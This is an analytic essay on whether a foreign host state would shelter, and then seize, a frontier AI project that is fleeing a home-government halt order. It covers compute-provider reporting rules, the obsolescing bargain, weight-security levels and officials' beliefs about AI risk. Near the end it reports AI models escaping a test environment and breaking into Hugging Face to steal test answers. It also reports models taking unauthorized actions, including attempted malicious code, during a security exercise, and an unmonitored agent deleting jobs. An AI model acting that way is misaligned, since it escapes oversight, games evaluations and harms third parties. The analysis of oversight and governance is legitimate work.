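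A private company with no debt and a rich, stubborn founder would be freer to shelter a project. It could ignore the stock market and wait to be paid. But few people could buy 60,000 advanced chips without borrowing, and most of those who could would have other businesses that a government could threaten.

### Making owners report their customers

An owner might also shelter a project without knowing it. Governments could reduce that risk by making compute providers check who their customers are, much as banks do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers secure the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and cut off any who break the rules. Providers would also identify anyone renting enough compute for frontier AI and report large training runs to the government.

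Providers could learn much about a customer's project without reading its code. Their billing records show how many chips a customer has and for how long. Multiplying the chips' combined top speed by the time and by a typical rate of use gives an estimate of the total computation. Other technical data that providers can already collect would help them tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Checking finer details, such as which data went into the training, would need methods still being developed.

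The proposal affects few customers. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in American policy at the time, would take about 60,000 H100s up to 90 days. That many chips would fill roughly one of IREN's 50 MW halls.

When they wrote, the United States had begun adopting part of this. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make American providers report foreign customers who trained such models, and the department proposed detailed rules in January 2024. The plan left out domestic customers and gave officials no explicit power to make a provider stop a dangerous training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill requiring operators of large clusters to identify such customers and be able to shut down their computing, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed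 it in September 2024.

Export controls have since restored some of these duties for a different purpose. The January 2026 rule on H200s and the November 16 rule on renting both push companies to check who uses their chips, but neither requires an owner to report that a customer is training a frontier model.

Even if a rule did require this, a dishonest owner could file a false report. Governments would have to compare the reports with records of chip sales and electricity use, which are harder for the owner to falsify because other companies keep them. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work may move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules.

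### How long could an owner hold out?

I think a private owner could keep a large training run going for a few days if the host government wanted it stopped, or perhaps a few weeks if a court intervened. The building can't move, and officials can have its electricity cut off, as Kazakhstan did to its bitcoin miners. Its power use is also hard to miss. A 150 MW bitcoin mine near the Kazakh city of Ekibastuz used five times the city's peak demand, so even a 50 MW data hall would use more than the whole city.

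An inattentive government might take months to act. The Pulitzer Center report describes how the Kazakh activist Arman Shuraev became suspicious of a metals company that seemed to use at least three times as much electricity as it should. He alleged that the site housed a large illegal cryptocurrency mine. One of the company's owners was the twin brother of the speaker of the lower house of parliament. If Shuraev was right, the mine may have lasted because its operators had powerful friends, in which case it is hardly an example of an owner acting alone.

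A halted AI project would get attention much sooner than a bitcoin mine. Its home state would probably contact the host government within days of finding it, so an owner who was still operating two months after that would have at least the host government's silent consent. Two months could be valuable to a project that was almost finished, but the hypothetical model would need 15 months in a 50 MW hall.

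A finished model could run for much longer. The invented model needs 32 older chips and about 12 kilowatts, which would not stand out on an ordinary office building's electricity bill. The owner might not know what the customer was running, and a provider that reported only large training runs would have nothing to report. Bitcoin miners still operate in China years after the government banned them, and a determined government might likewise spend years looking for the last copy of a model.

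## Would the host seize the model weights and the staff?

A project that needed shelter for more than a few weeks would depend on the host government, which could also seize it. Foreign mining and oil companies have long faced this danger. The economist Raymond Vernon described it in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and scholars now call it the obsolescing bargain.

A foreign investor is in the stronger position before it invests, because it can still take its money elsewhere, so the government offers good terms. Once the company has built a mine it can't move, the government can demand more. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages. It treats Vernon's model of this shift as a special case of a broader one, in which companies and governments keep renegotiating many different policies.

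### A gold mine in Mali

The Canadian company Barrick had operated in Mali for about thirty years when the government adopted a mining code that gave the state a bigger share of revenue. Gold prices were rising to a record high. In November 2024 Mali jailed four of Barrick's Malian employees, according to TRT Afrika's *Mali frees Barrick Gold employees after entering deal with the Canadian firm* (2025). The next month Mali issued an arrest warrant for Barrick's chief executive, and the company took the dispute to international arbitration.

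Arbitration did not stop Mali's government from seizing three tons of Barrick's gold, or a court from putting an outside administrator in charge of the mine in June 2025. Barrick's subsidiaries still legally owned the mine (Value the Markets, *Canadian gold miner placed under temporary provisional administration in Mali*), but they no longer controlled it. Under a settlement that November, Barrick agreed to pay $437 million and drop the arbitration. Mali returned the mine and the gold and released the employees (*Barrick regains Mali mine along with three tons of its gold*).

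Mali used the seizure to get better terms and did not keep the mine. A host might treat an AI project the same way, especially if it still needed the staff.

Outright seizures are less common than they used to be. Developing countries took over foreign companies most often in the 1970s. The number then fell, and rose again between the mid-1990s and 2006, but stayed below its earlier level. Mining and oil companies were the most exposed. Investors brought 746 disputes against host governments from 1999 to 2015, though many concerned taxes or regulations that reduced an investment's value.

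Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics*, found that developing countries seized mineral companies more often when prices were booming, although people usually blame seizures on political and economic crises. Tomz and Wright (2008) explain that a government that seizes an investment also gets the revenue the investor would have received in later years, and a boom makes that revenue larger. A government can also seize property out of desperation in a bad year. Which motive is stronger depends on how much risk its leaders will accept.

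The host would be most tempted to take over an AI project just after the team had produced something valuable, which would be the equivalent of a price boom.

### Who can threaten whom

| Stage | The project can threaten to | The host can threaten to |
|---|---|---|
| Before arrival | Choose another host, or obey the halt order | Refuse entry, or warn the home state |
| Installation | Stop setting up the machines | Withhold power, chips or visas |
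| Training | Slow down or stop work | Cut the power, or detain staff |
| Capable model exists | Refuse to build a better one | Run the model without the team, or hand the team over |

A fleeing project would start from a weaker position than Vernon's investor. A mining company can usually compare several countries or decline to invest, while a project under a halt order may have only one willing host and little time.

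The staff are probably safest during installation and training, when the host and the project need each other. The host has the chips and electricity, but an unfinished model is worth little without the people who know how to train it.

The staff lose bargaining power once a capable model exists, because the host can use it without them. They can still offer to build the next model, but that offer would lose value if the current model could do AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already plans for this possibility and sets one of its thresholds at a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

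If the project arrived with copied weights, the host could seize a capable model from the first day, so the staff would never have the strong opening position that Vernon described. After India's government passed restrictive laws, foreign manufacturers there lost their bargaining power over about fifteen years, but an AI team might lose most of its power within weeks.

A simple calculation shows why timing matters. The host gains by seizing the project if

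kV − C > sV

where V is the project's remaining value, s is the share that the host gets under its agreement, and k is the fraction of the value it could get without the team's cooperation. C is the cost of seizing, such as the loss of other investors' trust. In this invented example, s is 0.4 and C is 10.

| Stage | V | k | Seizing (kV − C) | Keeping the agreement (sV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 50 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 |
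| Training | 80 | 0.4 | 22 | 32 |
| Capable model exists | 150 | 0.7 | 95 | 60 |

The host keeps its word until the model works. The project could then still prevent a seizure by raising the host's share from 40% to just over 63%. It would probably make that offer, much as Barrick paid to get its mine back, but nothing would stop the host from asking for more the following year.

Technology can slow this process. *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* found that a company's level of technology seemed to affect how much of a subsidiary it owned, while the size of its investment did not seem to matter much. An AI team that kept making improvements the host could not reproduce would keep k low, and so would be better protected than a team that had only brought a lot of money.

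### Taking a copy

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the host could copy the weights and leave the project running. No mining country has that option. Mali, for example, had to take the mine from Barrick to control it. A host that copied the weights would have its own model as well as its share under the agreement. The team might never find out, because a thief can copy weights without changing the original file, as SecurityWeek notes.

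The usual measure of protection against such theft is a set of five security levels from Nevo and colleagues at RAND, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and company insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
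| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) had already acknowledged that the company's protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can stop such attackers.

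Laboratories have reasons not to tighten their security. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the Financial Times that doing so would require them to isolate their systems and restrict employees' access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that these measures could slow the development of new models. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry once models reach certain dangerous capabilities, but it won't promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't.

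These ratings assume that the attacker has to break in. A host government could send officials in openly, and it might own the building. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that data center owners may be a weak point even in a project's home country, although some readers disputed its reasoning.

Level 5 would be especially hard for a fleeing project to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft of the level's requirements, draws on American rules for protecting classified facilities. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach the level, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to do so. A fleeing project could get that kind of help only from its host, which is also the state most able to take the weights.

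### Keeping the people

The host could copy some of what the team knows, but not a researcher's judgment about which experiments to try or why a training run is failing. RAND researchers who studied how to protect AI know-how note that it is spread across code, documents and messages as well as people's heads, which makes it harder to contain than weights. To use what only the researchers know, the host would have to keep them willing to work, or at least unable to leave.

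The UAE's Project Raven shows how a host can change the terms after foreign experts arrive. Reuters reported in 2019 that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had helped the Emirati government hack targets including militants, journalists and human rights activists. The Americans first worked for a Maryland contractor, CyberPoint. The UAE then moved the program to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, and told the Americans to join it or go home, and some of them stayed while others left.

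Lori Stroud, who had worked for the US National Security Agency, joined DarkMatter. She told Reuters that she later discovered the program was also spying on Americans. After she raised this with her managers, they put her on leave and took her passport, and she could not fly home for about two months.

The UAE gained skilled foreign staff, moved them into DarkMatter, a company it controlled, and briefly held one who objected. Only in 2021 did three of the former operatives agree to pay the American government about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. But the people who refused to join DarkMatter could go home safely. AI researchers who defied a halt order might be arrested if they went home, so a similar ultimatum would leave them with a much worse choice.

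Many hosts could also control foreign staff less visibly, through immigration law. A foreign employee's right to stay often depends on a job, and until 2018 Qatar required most foreign workers to get their employer's permission to leave the country. Foreign engineers can normally ask their embassy for help if the host detains them, but a fugitive's embassy would represent the government that wanted to prosecute them.

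China already restricts the movement of its own AI researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in May that people doing important AI work at private companies need official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that the controls began at DeepSeek earlier in the year and that companies have asked some researchers to hand over their passports. Rules in force since July also limit companies' ability to send technical staff abroad (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*). A government that restricts its own citizens in this way, and that barred the founders of Manus from leaving, could easily do the same to foreign researchers.

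Captive researchers may not be very productive. The German specialists whom the Soviet Union held after 1945 became depressed once they had no real work. A host that wanted a better model every few months would have more reason to treat its researchers generously than one that only wanted to run the existing model.

### Could the project protect itself?

Before it moved, the project could ask for a contract that let an international tribunal settle disputes. But Barrick had access to a tribunal and still withdrew its claims to get its mine and employees back. A fugitive project would have a weaker case. Treaties that protect foreign investors usually depend on the investor's nationality, and the project's home state would hardly want to help it. Courts can also refuse to enforce an award that violates their country's public policy, and an award based on a contract to continue banned work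 probably would.

Spreading the compute over several countries would leave each host with less to seize, but it would make a large training run harder. If each site held a full copy of the weights, several governments would also have the chance to take one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a similar problem for ordinary companies, whose risk of theft grows as they add data centers whose owners provide varying levels of security.

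Encryption can protect stored weights from a thief who lacks the key. But the host could demand the key from the staff and deny them electricity, visas or permission to leave until they handed it over. Encryption may also become less reliable. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on December 2 that recent discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption systems now in use.

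The staff's best protection would be a believable threat to leave. That threat would be strongest if another host wanted them or their home state offered an amnesty. An amnesty would help the home state even if few people accepted it, because the host would have to treat those who stayed better or risk losing them. However, the host could take the staff's passports, and it would keep any weights it had already copied.

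A host might leave the weights and staff alone to attract other projects later. But unlike a tax haven, it might not expect a second client, in which case a good reputation would be worth less to it than a frontier model.

### What expected seizure does to each side

Researchers who expected the host to take their work would have less reason to flee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 20% chance of building a successful model, which it values at 100 if it keeps control and at 10 if the host takes over. If the team sees no chance of seizure, the expected value of fleeing is 20. If it sees a 70% chance, the expected value is 7.4. A team that counted exile as a loss of 10 would flee in the first case and stay home in the second.

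The risk of seizure would matter less to researchers who only wanted the model to exist, whoever controlled it. For everyone else, it is another reason to prefer a well-governed host, though such states may be the least willing to defy a powerful home state.

A host has more reason to shelter a project if it can later seize the model. The dependent host in the earlier example refused a project with a 0.2 chance of success because it expected to gain 23 and lose 42. If owning the model outright raised its strategic value from 100 to 200, the expected gain would rise to 43 and the host would accept. But if fear of seizure drove away enough good staff to cut the chance of success to 0.15, the expected gain would fall to 33 and the host would refuse again. A host would therefore have reason to promise the project independence and break the promise later.

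### Safety after a seizure

A project might take fewer precautions after being seized. Much of the protection against misuse of a commercial model is separate from its weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, for example, but Fable 5 comes with more software that blocks dangerous requests. A government that took only the weights would get the model without that software.

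The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise for AI models 122 times in July 2026. The models had internet access, and some had their usual safeguards turned off. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The test conditions were unusual, but a host that wanted the model for hacking might choose similar ones.

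The people who understood the model's faults might also be gone or afraid to report them. Even Anthropic, with its own staff in place, failed to monitor some AI agents on a sensitive computer cluster and discovered the problem only after one of them deleted many jobs. A ministry that had just taken over an unfamiliar model would probably miss more.

Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable systems have controls that limit everyone with access, including the chief executive. If the host seized the project, the country's ruler might have the most power over the model, and no employee could enforce such limits on a head of state.

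A seizure could reduce safety only slightly if the team had already abandoned its precautions to keep working after the halt order. A cautious government might even handle the model more safely than the team, by isolating it and stopping further training while its own experts studied it. But the government would have seized the project to use the model, and each month of study would delay that.

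## How far do leaders' beliefs about AI danger decide the matter?

A host whose leaders fear frontier AI would worry about the project itself as well as about punishment. It would shelter the project only if

E + pS > qL + (1 − r)cH

where c is the chance that the project causes a catastrophe if it runs, H is what the host would lose in one, and r is the chance that the project would run elsewhere anyway. The factor (1 − r) is there because refusing protects the host only if it stops the project. A large enough catastrophe would reach the host wherever the project ran.

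In the earlier invented example, a dependent host expected to gain 53 and lose 42 from a promising project, a surplus of 11. Suppose its leaders put c at 5% and H at 1,000. If nobody else would host the project, r is 0 and the danger term is 50, so the host refuses. If the leaders are 90% sure that someone else would host it, r is 0.9 and the danger term is 5, so the host accepts, even though its leaders think the project is just as dangerous.

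So a host that believes in the danger will be deterred only if it also believes that refusing would make a difference. With c at 5%, this host refuses only if it thinks r is below 0.78. With r at 0.9, it refuses only if it thinks c is above 11%.

Leaders' fear of AI also changes the lesson from tax havens, where the last one open can charge the most. The leaders of the last willing compute haven would know that refusing would end the project. Even if being the last option doubled E from 3 to 6, the state's surplus would rise only to 14, far below a danger term of 50.

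### Four beliefs about the danger

Leaders may think that AI is very dangerous, that the danger is real but manageable, that people exaggerate it, or that talk of danger is a pretext for keeping other countries behind. The table applies each belief to the same host, again with invented numbers.

| What the leaders believe | c | r | S | Danger term | Surplus | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
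| Very dangerous, and refusing would stop it | 5% | 0 | 100 | 50 | −39 | Refuses |
| Very dangerous, but someone else would host it | 5% | 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 6 | Shelters |
| Real but manageable | 0.5% | 0.5 | 100 | 2.5 | 8.5 | Shelters |
| Exaggerated | 0 | Any | 100 | 0 | 11 | Shelters |
| A pretext | 0 | Any | 120 | 0 | 21 | Shelters |

S is higher in the last row because leaders who think the home state is protecting a lead will assume the lead is worth having.

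A government that thinks it can manage the danger might shelter a project for safety's sake. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% under its own supervision and 8% under a rival's, and is 90% sure that the rival would take the project if it refused. Refusing would then carry a 7.2% chance of catastrophe (90% of 8%), so by its own estimates sheltering the project is safer.

### What surveys of officials and experts found

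*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July, 87% of whom were working or had worked for the US government. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave a lower figure, typically between 1% and 5%.

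The survey also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. The largest group, 35%, said less than 1%, but 12% said 20% or more. Of the 56 people who gave figures for both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. Many people close to government therefore think the risk is already too high, yet their government has continued to pursue AI.

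If people like these ran the dependent host and put r at 0.9, most would presumably accept the project, because few seem to put the danger above 11%. They were estimating the danger from all AI, so their figure for a single project should be lower. The sample was not representative. The researchers found participants through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work.

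Evidence on legislators is thinner. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to find and score public statements by every member of Congress, a method its author calls noisy. It found that few members paid much attention to human-level AI, while both parties worried about China. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), more than 110 British lawmakers have recognized superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI is a campaign group that briefs lawmakers and asks them to sign, so its total reflects how many it persuaded rather than how common the belief is.

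Experts disagree about which dangers matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts picked their top three concerns from a list of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 36% of European policy experts expected AI's effects to be transformative within two decades, but only 18% expected extreme risks.

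AI researchers seem more worried. In one large survey, half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential threat.

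*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared seven countries. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. People with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Officials tend to come from this group, though these respondents were not necessarily officials.

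None of these surveys reports separately on officials in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where a fleeing project might actually go.

### What leaders say in public

American leaders mostly talk about China. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development. President Trump compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

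Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said more explicitly that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't quite share human goals (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, 2026). He accepts that there is a danger but thinks losing the race would be worse.

Lawmakers can sound more worried in smaller meetings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes an April roundtable where members of both parties voiced their fears about the technology.

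Chinese officials combine concern with suspicion. The minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the regime's own security, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Two weeks later, China's ambassador in Washington called for joint "guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). But in December, Gao Wen, a government adviser on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

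The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay where he also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China and to restrict China's use of data centers abroad. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei may sincerely fear the technology, but his proposals would also have helped the United States stay ahead.

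The UAE has sent mixed signals. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, has compared excessive regulation of AI to the Ottoman restrictions on the printing press, which he blames for holding the region back. But in 2024 G42 joined 15 other AI companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below set limits. G42 was seeking American chips at the time, which gave it good reason to look responsible.

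In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from America, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for AI safety research. This suggests its government takes the danger seriously, though hosting such meetings also suits a small state that wants good relations with both powers.

European leaders have moved towards lighter rules. The European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay its AI regulations, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law.

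All these statements serve someone's interests. A country that is behind has reason to oppose a freeze, and one that is ahead has reason to say that only its rival is dangerous. Leaders' statements are therefore a poor guide to how they would decide in private whether to shelter a fleeing project.

### Signatures and votes

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." The signatories included the United States, China, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Indonesia. According to Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the declaration's only binding commitment was to meet again, so signing it required almost nothing of these governments.

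Refusing to sign is equally hard to interpret. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris summit. Vice President JD Vance warned there against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the statement didn't adequately address national security. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. Washington objected to the UN's role, which a government can do while still believing AI is dangerous.

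Signatures may change r more than c. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says its campaign statement was meant to create common knowledge, so that lawmakers who feared superintelligence could see that others did too. If governments likewise promised publicly to refuse halted projects, each would have less reason to assume its neighbor would accept one.

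### Would someone else do it anyway?

Two possible hosts that both fear a project will each refuse it if they trust the other to refuse, but both may accept it if each expects the other to accept. Arbel and Tokson similarly describe the AI race as a belief that comes true because people act on it.

The argument that someone else will do it also treats r as all or nothing. The next host might have fewer chips or take months to agree. Refusing would then at least delay the project, which could matter a lot if the home state used the time to find the weights.

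Abiri disputes the related claim that countries must give up AI safety rules to win the race. The claim depends on three assumptions, and Abiri rejects each of them. They are that a lead will last, that rules slow developers significantly, and that being first adds more to a country's security than haste takes away. On a popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though America had far more compute.

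Abiri also disputes the claim that democracies must build the most powerful AI first to make it safe, because other countries can steal or copy a model and remove its safeguards, so being first does not give its developer lasting control. Others say that safety researchers need to study the newest models. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to current models and still can't reliably prevent deception. In the 1970s, biologists paused some genetic experiments, agreed on containment rules and then resumed, which suggests that caution need not end research.

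The best reply to Abiri is that AI may soon improve itself. A laboratory whose models sped up its own research might gain a permanent lead, and how quickly rivals caught up in 2024 would be a poor guide to the future. Arbel and Tokson, who also reject the race, say self-improvement could create a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up.

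Safety rules are much milder than a halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race too little to matter. Even if that is right, a halt on one side could still let the other catch up.

Abiri's point about fast catch-up weakens both a host's reasons to accept the project and its reasons to refuse. If a lead disappears within months, the project is worth less. Halving S would make the tempted host refuse even if it didn't fear AI, just as halving the chance of success did. But leaders who expect the knowledge to spread anyway will also think that refusing achieves little.

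### What could change their minds?

A serious accident would probably change beliefs fastest. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories then signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

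OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading supporter of fast development. He said the break-in had forced the company to pause its own training, and that the world might have to pace AI's progress (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). But Trump and Beijing both rejected a slowdown less than two months later. The break-in, which killed nobody, changed the minds of people close to it more than those of heads of government. An accident that killed many people might have a much wider effect, especially in the country where it happened.

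The home state could also share intelligence about the project. Other governments might doubt it, as many doubted American intelligence after the 2003 claims about Iraqi weapons proved false. In early 2022 some European governments doubted accurate American warnings that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Evidence that a host's own experts could test would be more persuasive, but showing them how the model was dangerous might also teach them how to use it.

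Warnings from the project's own staff are harder to dismiss, because the staff know the model and usually lose money if the work stops. But a host might hear mostly from the staff who fled, who would tend to be the ones who thought the danger smallest and would also need the host's protection. The home state could send researchers who had stayed behind, ideally including some who had at first opposed the halt.

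Better-informed leaders might also worry more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This doesn't prove that learning about the risks causes concern, since worried people may be more likely to read about them.

### How a host would read a halt order

A halt order is evidence of danger, because a government rarely closes one of its most valuable companies without a reason. The order will do less to change a host's mind if the host can imagine plausible reasons for it other than danger.

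Suppose the tempted host thinks there is a 20% chance that the project is very dangerous, meaning it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that otherwise it is harmless. The overall chance of catastrophe, c, is then 2%. If r is 0.6, the danger term is 8, which is less than the surplus of 11, so the host would accept.

Now the home state issues its order. If the host believes that the home state would halt 80% of very dangerous projects but only 20% of harmless ones, it should raise its estimate that the project is very dangerous from 20% to 50%. The danger term rises to 20, and the host refuses. If the host thinks the home state would also halt 60% of harmless projects, perhaps to protect a favored company or keep a military secret, the estimate rises only to 25%. The danger term is then 10, and the host still accepts.

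Even an order that the host trusts could backfire by showing that the project works. If the order also raised the host's estimate of the project's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, the host's surplus would rise from 11 to 31, and the host would accept despite a danger term of 20. Something similar has happened without a halt order. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

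A home state could make its halt order more believable by making sacrifices that other states could see. It could halt all its own laboratories, stop its army from using the model, and let foreign experts check that the machines were off. If it stopped one company while the company's rivals and the military carried on, many hosts would conclude that the state wanted the model for itself.
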